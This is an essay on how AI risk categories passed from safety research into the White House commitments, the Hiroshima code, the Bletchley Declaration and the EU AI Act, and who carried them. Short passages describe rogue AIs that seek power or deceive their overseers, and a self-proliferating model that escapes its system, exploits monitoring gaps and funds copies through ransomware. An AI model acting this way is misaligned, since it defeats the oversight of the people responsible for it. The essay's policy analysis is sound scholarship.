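# How AI safety risk categories entered law and compliance writing, and what changed on the way

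## What categories of AI risk did researchers use?

Researchers usually sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into types. The simplest division separates harm that people cause deliberately with AI from harm that follows when a system goes wrong. In 2019 two political scientists argued for a third type, harm that grows out of competition and incentives. Since 2023 versions of these types have appeared in government declarations, the European Union's AI Act, American state laws, technical standards, company policies, and law firms' notes to clients.

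Researchers use risk categories to organise their thinking, but a category written into law can determine which company has to test a product, report a failure or pay a fine. A harm that fits no legal category may end up as nobody's responsibility. Legislators can also borrow a term such as "misuse" or "systemic risk" from researchers and apply it to a different set of cases, and a reader who knows only one of the two senses may not notice.

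### Misuse, accident and structure

By the late 2010s, the standard categories of AI risk were misuse and accidents. The technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when, for example, designers give a machine-learning system the wrong objective. With this term, its authors could discuss practical engineering faults without telling stories about superintelligent machines.

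*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts with two categories, misuse risk and accident risk. It defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking video for political disruption or sending a drone that carries a bomb and finds its own way to a target. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

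Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories tend to direct attention only to the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The test behind both categories is whether changing one agent would prevent the harm. For misuse, that agent is a malicious individual whose motives or access one might change, and for accidents, it is an engineer who could have been more careful. In many situations, they argued, the risk would stay about the same whichever individual one replaced. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

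Their historical example was the railway. On one account of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking train schedules forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to widen the war. In this account, the trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

The structural view covers both how AI affects its surroundings and how those surroundings affect AI. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count monopolistic markets, the replacement of workers and the erosion of privacy among AI's effects on its surroundings. In the other direction, a military may know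 that autonomous weapons are prone to accidents and field them anyway because its rival's weapons operate at machine speed.

It is doubtful that structural risk amounts to a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective. It argues that any accident or misuse can have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. That is a sound reading of the 2019 article, but it makes structural risk hard to write into law, because a legal definition has to settle which cases it covers. Legal scholars still adopted the three names. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an article on the EU law while it was still a proposal, opens with accident, misuse and structural risks and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third.

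### One crash, three readings

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes without assigning legal fault.

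Treating the crash as an accident puts the focus on the software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, first classified her as a vehicle, and never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions, which made movement harder to predict. Uber later changed this. Writing nine months before the board finished, Zwetsloot and Dafoe stressed that the car had detected her early enough to stop. The final report gives the perception failure more weight than they did.

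The misuse category fits this case badly. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she had a television show streaming on her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. Her conduct could be stretched to count as "unethical" use, but she did not mean to hurt anyone, so nothing here counts as misuse if the category requires intent to harm.

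The structural reading of the crash starts with the braking systems. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself. Uber's own software waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, and it did not brake hard if that could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on and the sensors working perfectly. In the simulations, the car missed her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three times.

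According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the automatic braking was off because engineers feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Business Insider, citing employees and internal documents, reported that the decision came partly from a wish to give the chief executive a good ride, which was planned for about a month after the crash. The reasons in the NTSB report are technical. The two radar systems used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, the Volvo's brake module could not prioritise between two sets of commands, and Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Both accounts could be true, because a car that brakes needlessly is dangerous and also makes a poor impression. But the evidence for the competitive motive is insiders'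 word, and the crash is a weaker example of competitive pressure than its frequent retelling suggests.

Other findings by the board support a structural reading better. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona's transport department supervised the testing too loosely, and federal guidance offered no way to evaluate such a system. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". His remark closely resembles the view Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out in their Lawfare article, but he was referring more to one company's habits than to a market.

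### Two later schemes

A company's bad habits have a category of their own in the scheme of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Writing at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, they limited themselves to disasters on a very large scale and named four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- malicious use, an intentional cause, which covers terrorism with engineered pathogens but also propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance
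- the AI race, an "environmental/structural" cause, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them
- organizational risks, an accidental cause, where a weak safety culture lets a laboratory leak a dangerous model, lose it to thieves or suppress its own staff's warnings
- rogue AIs, an internal cause, where a system pursues a flawed goal, seeks power or deceives the people in charge of it.

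Hendrycks and colleagues proposed different remedies for each source of risk. For malicious use, they proposed restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For the AI race, they proposed safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They proposed audits and better information security for organizations, and mostly technical research for rogue AIs. A government that leaves out one of the four categories will therefore tend to leave out its remedies too.

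The grouping with the most official standing comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and makes no policy recommendations. It sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The report's two examples are disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy, meaning people's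 capacity to form and act on their own judgements. The report warns that the groups overlap and do not cover everything.

The third group used to be larger. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, listed what the previous edition had under systemic risks: labour markets, a global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. Only labour markets still has its own section in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a wider brief. Dividing the work this way is defensible, but a legislator who takes the 2026 list as complete will not realise that it leaves out other risks by design.

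| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | The first scheme includes any unethical use; the other two require an intention to harm |
| Accident | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | Malfunctions | Only the second scheme separates a developer's failings from a system's own goals |
| Structure: AI's effect on its surroundings | Partly in AI race (unemployment, automated warfare) | Systemic risks | The third scheme has no section on nuclear or military stability |
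| Structure: the surroundings' effect on AI | AI race | No group | The third scheme treats pressure for speed as an obstacle to managing risk |

The first row lines up well and the last hardly at all. Competitive pressure does appear in the 2026 edition, in the chapter on risk management, where it helps to explain why institutions struggle to handle the other risks. So "systemic" there takes over roughly the first half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view and leaves out the second, the half that their Uber example was meant to illustrate. (In EU law "systemic risk" means something else again, as Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote.)

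*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, revised the categories again by splitting accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and a mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. The paper defines structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This is almost the same test as in 2019, but the paper does not address these risks, because each tends to need its own approach and because a developer has little power over the norms and institutions involved. That limit is reasonable for a technical paper from a company.

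### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Four years after the Lawfare article, the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older pair of terms, "accident" and "misuse", in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). His subject was existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger of human extinction or something comparable. He expected that, without regulation to prevent it, people would by default be reckless and negligent in deploying any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world, when most of those involved would merely have accepted some risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. In a later note, he clarified that either word may be harmless alone and that he objected to presenting them as the only two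 choices.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied under the post that the connotations are reversed for products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds to Shah as though no person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but kept a narrower objection, that the word "accident" leads people to conclude that developers should simply take more care and to overlook the incentives that push developers to take less.

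Shah seems to be right about everyday usage. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word in a narrower technical sense, for a failure that happens even though the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. The Uber crash was not an accident by that definition, given what the board found out about the company's practices, and it was not misuse either. Negligence therefore fits neither category, which was Krueger's complaint.

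Lawyers can draw finer distinctions. A comment under the *Clarifications* post lists five grades of culpability: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence, and an accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The commenter matches misuse with intent. If "accident" means everything else, it combines four grades that a court might treat very differently.

Dobbe, who comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies machines together with the people and organisations around them, makes a similar objection to the official grouping, arguing that nobody should describe foreseeable malfunction as a cause of "unintended" harm. Researchers' differing uses of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* show the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses it to illustrate unintentional failure, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it to illustrate organizational risk. Barkett,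 Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use it with Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to argue that structural dynamics make institutions drift towards failure and that AI developers now face the same dynamics. All three descriptions of the *Challenger* disaster can be true, but they lead to different remedies, so whoever drafts a rule has to choose between them.

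### Kinds of legal text

That decision matters more in some kinds of document than in others. A statute imposes duties on the people and companies it covers, and a regulator or court can penalise those who breach them. An EU regulation such as the AI Act has the same force in every member state, without a separate national law.

The recitals of an EU law come before its numbered articles and explain what the legislators intended. A recital creates no duty by itself, so a company cannot breach it, but a court can use it to interpret an unclear article. A risk that appears only in a recital can still influence how a regulator reads the rest of the law.

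A voluntary code does not bind companies that stay out of it. But where a statute backs the code, a company that follows it may be able to use it to show that it meets the statute's duties, while a company that declines has to show this some other way. Standards, which expert bodies write as descriptions of good practice, are also voluntary at first. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* names two that were under development in 2022, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the international bodies ISO and IEC. A standard gains legal effect when a statute refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

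A client alert is a short note in which a law firm tells clients what a new rule means for them. It has no legal force, but a manager who reads the alert and doesn't read the statute will build a compliance programme around the risks in the alert.

### Five outcomes

A reader can see what happened to a category when it entered a legal or compliance text by taking the researchers' definition and a few of its standard cases, then looking for those cases in the new text. There are five possible results.

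- Kept: the standard cases all still fall under the category, and the text attaches some requirement to them.
- Narrowed: some of the cases now fall outside, and no new ones have come in.
- Weakened: the category is there by name, but a company could ignore the passage and still comply with the text.
- Reinterpreted: the word is the same, and the cases that used to define it have given way to different ones.
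- Dropped: neither the word nor the cases appear, under that name or another.

The last test needs the most care, because a text can require a company to prevent accidents without using the word "accident". Whether a passage counts as weakened also depends on the type of text. A voluntary code imposes no duty on companies that haven't signed it, so it should fairly be judged by whether a company that has signed could ignore the passage and still comply with the code. A text can also be both narrowed and weakened, if it covers fewer cases and requires little in those that remain.

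Whether a law seems to have changed a risk category can also depend on which definition it is compared with. A law that covers only deliberate harm is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "misuse" but matches Hendrycks and colleagues' "malicious use". The narrower definition is the fairer comparison for misuse because two of the three schemes use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 definitions work better for accident and structural risk because the later schemes split up accident risk and leave out part of structural risk.

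## How did the researchers' lists reach official texts, and who carried them?

Between July 2023 and the summer of 2024, companies and governments agreed on four texts that list the dangers of advanced AI and share much of their wording. The earliest is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), a set of voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The companies promised to "red-team" their new models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses) and to give "significant attention" to five areas of risk. The promise applied only to generative models more powerful than any then released.

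In October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU attends, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code). It is also voluntary, and its list has seven items. Days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a political statement that describes the risks of the most capable models in one paragraph. The last of the four is *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act (2024). It explains what the legislators meant by "systemic risk", a term defined in Article 3(65).

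| Risk | White House (July 2023) | Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Recital 110 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Adds nuclear, and a mention of non-state actors | Biotechnology only | All four kinds; drops non-state actors |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting flaws, with a remark on defensive uses | Same, remark included | Cybersecurity, without detail | Same, without the remark |
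| Use of tools, control of physical systems | Included | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Absent | As in the Hiroshima code |
| Self-replication | Included | Adds "training other models" | Absent | As in the Hiroshima code |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Adds breaches of law, including privacy law | Bias, but not among the particular risks of the most capable models | Keeps bias, drops breaches of law |
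| Disinformation, threats to democratic values | Not in the list | Added | Disinformation only | As in the Hiroshima code |
| Chain reaction across a city or community | Absent | Added | Absent | As in the Hiroshima code |
| Misuse and control | Misuse only | Risks "whether accidental or intentional" | Adds "issues of control" | Same words as Bletchley |

The Hiroshima code repeats every item in the White House list in the same order, adds something to each except the one on cyberattack, and ends with two new items. Recital 110 keeps all seven Hiroshima items in that order, but its drafters mostly cut the wording. They removed a remark, found in both earlier texts, that cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system". Software owners can use the ability to find flaws to repair them, just as intruders can use it to break in. The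 drafters may have only wanted a shorter sentence, but a company whose product looks for security holes will find that ability described in the recital only as a danger.

The promise attached to the list changed as well. The companies at the White House undertook to give the risks "significant attention". Organizations that follow the Hiroshima code devote attention to them "as appropriate", and recital 110 only reports that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention. The list therefore grew longer while the undertaking that went with it grew weaker. (Other parts of the AI Act do impose duties concerning systemic risk, but those duties do not come from this sentence.)

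### A missing comma

The clearest sign of copying is a missing comma. The companies' July 2023 commitments cover the ways in which AI can lower barriers to four activities: "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The Hiroshima code omits the comma after "design", so the phrase reads "design acquisition, or use". Recital 110 has the same phrase, also without the comma. Two Japanese ministries host copies of the code and both copies lack the comma, so the omission is not one website's error.

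Read literally, the shorter version no longer covers getting hold of a finished weapon and instead covers getting hold of a design. Courts are unlikely to insist on that reading. The comma matters more as evidence of where the wording came from. Scholars use shared errors to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from, because two scribes can easily write the same correct sentence independently but are much less likely to make the same mistake.

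The missing comma is weak evidence on its own, since two typists could each have dropped it, but the Hiroshima code and the recital share other oddities. Both warn of effects on "an entire domain activity", presumably meaning a domain of activity, and both have the awkward phrase "risks from models of making copies of themselves". The recital also has an error of its own. The Hiroshima code refers to the ways in which systems can "enable vulnerability discovery", while the recital refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". Someone apparently made the clause passive and dropped the word "which".

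The clause on weapons changed in a similar way. The code refers to lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development", and the recital to lower barriers "including for weapons development". The recital omits the non-state actors but keeps the word "including", so weapons, which were the subject of the clause, now look like one example among others.

The step from Washington to the G7 is just as easy to follow. Both texts contain an identical remark on defensive uses and share details outside the risk list, such as the suggestion that companies encourage outsiders to report flaws through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes".

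The recital's reference to risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Neither the White House text nor the Hiroshima code has anything like this phrase. The British hosts may have taken it from an earlier paper, but among these four texts it originated in the declaration. Fortune (2023) picked out the reference to human intent when the declaration appeared, and treated the document as a record of what the signatories understood at the time.

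The phrase recognisably derives from the researchers' pair, misuse and accident. Misuse is now strictly intentional, as in the later research schemes. The accident category is narrower than it was in 2019, and now means a failure of control over a system that does not do what people intended. A self-driving car that misreads a pedestrian would easily fit the old category, but only arguably the new one.

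### Self-replication before July 2023

The copying after July 2023 is well documented in the texts themselves. The origin of the White House list is harder to establish because the list cites no research. The best clue is its strangest item, the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'", which legislators had not been worrying about.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation with early access to the model. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed more generally that developers test for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, for instance tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would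 assess whether a model was capable of such harm and whether it was inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Besides copying itself, a model capable of self-proliferation could break out of the computer system it runs on, exploit gaps in the monitoring of its behaviour, earn money through crowdwork or ransomware, and use that money to rent computing power for running many other AI systems.

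The item in the White House list is narrower than this description. Any computer can easily copy a file. A self-copying model is dangerous because it can escape and earn the income that keeps its copies running, and the companies' commitments mention neither ability. The Hiroshima code then added "or training other models", which resembles the researchers' separate entry on AI development. But Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with models that build dangerous systems or greatly speed up people who do, and the Hiroshima wording has no such limit. Researchers kept the fuller idea. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on measuring dangerous capabilities, recounts that Phuong and colleagues later turned the framework into tests, including tests for self-proliferation.

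The July commitments may have drawn on the GPT-4 tests through the May paper. The timing fits, and so do the participants, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all took part in the commitments. The wording adds little support because "self-proliferation" and "self-replicate" are different terms. The link is therefore plausible but much less certain than the one between the Hiroshima code and the recital.

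If the May paper was a source, the White House list took from it mostly what a human attacker would want. Three of the paper's nine capabilities have a clear counterpart in the list: cyber-offence, weapons and, in reduced form, self-proliferation. The missing capabilities include deception and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to tell whether people are testing it or using it in earnest. Those two would matter most if a misaligned system were trying to escape oversight. Self-replication is the only item in the White House list that makes little sense without a system acting on its own.

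Structural risk had already dropped out before that selection. Shevlane and colleagues, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, put it outside the scope of their paper because testing a model reveals less about risks that depend heavily on factors outside it. Dafoe was a co-author of the paper, as was Jess Whittlestone, who had worked on the later post clarifying what structural risk meant. Shevlane and colleagues also left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy would be more relevant there. They cited work on this problem led by the AI researcher Deborah Raji. This second exclusion covers much of what people ordinarily call an accident.

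Both exclusions make sense in a paper about a new kind of test. The White House list was also a list of things to test for, because it was part of a promise about red-teaming, and later lists were based on it. The Hiroshima code and recital 110 have a wider purpose than testing, but the core of each list is still things that testers can look for inside one model. No lobbyist or official had to remove the race between developers, because the researchers' list of dangerous capabilities did not include it.

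The ideas that reached the official lists also came from a small and rather unrepresentative part of safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the field is much broader than its public image. The review covers 383 papers, screened from a search of two academic databases and from references followed from influential work. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning how a system copes with corrupted or unusual data. The smallest of the review's eight types of risk was "undesirable behavior", which includes whether a system would resist correction. The search closed on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, and largely missed unreviewed papers and online forums, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears.

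### Who carried them

Governments are the best-documented carriers, and their public dealings are enough to explain this part of the lists' route. In the introduction to the July commitments, the White House announced that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and three months later the G7 had a code containing the same list. The EU took part in the G7 discussions and was a party to the Bletchley Declaration. In December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit, its Parliament and member states reached their political deal on the AI Act. The negotiators had two recent international texts to draw on, and the recital explicitly refers to "international approaches".

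Companies also carried the lists into official texts, and some of them employed the researchers who wrote those lists. Of the 21 people who wrote the May 2023 paper, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and the rest at universities and non-profit organisations. When one of these companies promised a government that it would test for cyber and weapons skills, its own staff had already proposed such testing in print.

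*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) tracks OpenAI's vocabulary over the same period. It collects 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, and counts key terms by year. Forms of "safe" rose from 64 mentions in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, while "risk" rose from 45 to 203 to 386. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles. The yearly figures are raw counts, so some of the rise may come from OpenAI publishing more. The study doesn't prove that the company brought these terms into law, but it does show that by 2023 a leading developer was describing its problems in the language of safety and risk that the official texts also used.

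The government AI safety institutes arrived too late to have carried the first lists into official texts. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit (Deepak P., 2024, *AI Safety*), when the White House and Hiroshima lists already existed. The institutes matter for what came afterwards, which involved the same people and firms. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper as the Alignment Research Center's representative, was in line for a post at the American institute. Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety* reported that the institute's consortium of some 200 members included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, an academic who also co-wrote the May paper, later led the international safety report and helped draft the EU's Code of Practice.

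Social scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) adopts a definition of the term as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. The paper argued, three years before any of the four texts, that AI researchers had several of the features that make such groups persuasive. The researchers had access to top decision-makers in companies and politics, and they were trying to influence the initial terms of the debate and its technical stages. A list of things to test for, written before there is any law, belongs to that early, technical part of policymaking.

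The fullest study of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined how the community develops and maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one community, with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which Ahmed and colleagues say ensures that they will keep contributing to the global debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and uses it to describe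 close-knit networks that share a jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation, with some risk of groupthink.

Ahmed also described a route through the press in an interview with UCLA DataX, *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. Philanthropies fund journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and by Ahmed's estimate about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential figures in AI come from the safety field. Non-expert readers may take their views for the consensus.

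Forums and prize competitions can explain how people with certain ideas came to be in the right offices, but not who wrote a given clause. Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to trace a sentence from a research paper into a regulation. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) accepted their account of how the community spread but doubted that the community had much effect. He pointed out that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development had not slowed anything, and that regulation had not substantially changed the laboratories' ambitions. This is a demanding test, since a group that fails to slow an industry can still supply the vocabulary governments use to regulate it.

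### Washington and London

Journalists instead looked for influence in who paid AI advisers. In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation based on documents and interviews. It found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. The three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks that advise on AI, and it had financial and personal links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

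Critics in the article, including Raji, feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Some in the network favoured a licensing system that would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI, which Raji thought would entrench the largest firms. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowship arrangement a conflict of interest.

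The organisations and Senate offices described rejected most of these claims. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows, and that licensing would burden rich companies more than small ones. Horizon's executive director said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said the senator decided policy, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had only limited involvement in AI. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview.

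Horizon's director was Remco Zwetsloot, apparently the same person who wrote the 2019 article on structural risk with Dafoe. If the fellows had carried their director's categories into government, structural risk would probably appear in at least one of the official lists of 2023, but it isn't in any of them.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later examined people who had worked inside the White House. It used records released under freedom of information law, which show that Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the same think tank to help shape the administration's AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.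 The newspaper also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. The main achievement it credits to Buchanan is restricting chip exports to China, which has little to do with any list of risks.

The public record on these points is thinner for London. In 2023, Laurie Clarke investigated the advisers around Prime Minister Rishi Sunak for Politico. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the article in arguing that existential risk took over the policy debate that year. Politico went further in its Washington investigation, stating that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Company leaders also had access. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. He is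 therefore a likely carrier of the general concern, but the briefing does not connect him with the wording of the Bletchley Declaration.

### Did the researchers cause the rules?

Matching punctuation proves that one drafter had another's text, but not that governments would have done nothing without the researchers. At least three other influences could have led governments to act.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains when governments became interested in lists of dangerous capabilities. Such lists could have interested them earlier, but hardly any government had asked for one. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as being in "a state of panic" by the time Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023. Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and lawmakers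 were only beginning to work out how to respond to chatbots. The warning came from the safety community, but it found an audience largely because millions of people had tried ChatGPT. The EU is a partial exception, because the first draft of its AI Act dates from April 2021, so neither ChatGPT nor the warning can explain why it decided to have a law at all.

Company lobbying is harder to assess, because companies wanted different things at different moments. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon relays the strongest version of the argument, which is that talk of the end of civilization is a deliberate distraction from privacy, bias and copyright, where regulation could hurt the firms soon. Bordelon thought this was too simple, since even critics believed that most of the people involved were sincere. The four texts do not fit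 the distraction theory well either. Extinction appears in none of them. The first list, which the companies accepted, includes bias and discrimination, and the G7 governments added privacy and data protection.

A milder suspicion is that the lists suited the companies. No list names market concentration or the race between developers as a risk, though these two problems come most directly from the companies' own position. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, with a passing reference to "the acceleration of investment in technology". The July commitments were also meant to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect, so a company that had already organised its testing around five areas had good reason to hope that any later law would cover the same five. A company could want a familiar list and still oppose binding duties. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's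 chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

No published account shows what security agencies contributed to these lists, but the vocabulary suggests that someone from their world was involved. Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "weapons acquisition" and gave a bioweapon as their example. "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" (CBRN) is an older set phrase from defence and emergency planning, and the G7 drafters completed it by adding nuclear weapons, which the White House had left out. An official used to the four-part phrase would naturally include them, while someone starting from what a chatbot might teach an amateur would have less reason to, because fissile material is so hard to get. "Non-state actors" is also a phrase that such an official would naturally use. Here too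 the categories of people overlap, since Matheny had worked on technology at the National Security Council.

The funded network's members asked most openly for licensing, but none of the four texts requires it. Politico's investigation names several members who promoted it, including Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. His colleague Jeff Alstott claimed to have shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. The texts did include a handful of risk names, with soft commitments attached. This suggests that the network's members had good access but limited power over the outcome.

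Deepak P. claims that enthusiasm for AI safety changed the meaning of "safety" in the AI Act itself. In the 2021 draft, the word mostly referred to people's health and safety, or to the components that keep a product safe. By December 2023, he argues, the AI itself had to be safe, and structural harm such as discrimination by opaque systems had lost priority. His evidence is one sentence in a European Parliament press release, which also mentions fundamental rights and democracy. A press release is poor evidence of what a statute means, and recital 110 would have supported his claim only in part, because its borrowed lists include discrimination.

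A fifth document, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, is the one where researchers may have shaped binding rules. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported in December that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee repeated this account in a letter (2024) and added that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September. The letter is partisan and mainly about censorship. The order may have followed Alstott's testimony, but he gave it only six weeks before the signing and may have been recommending what he knew to be in the draft.

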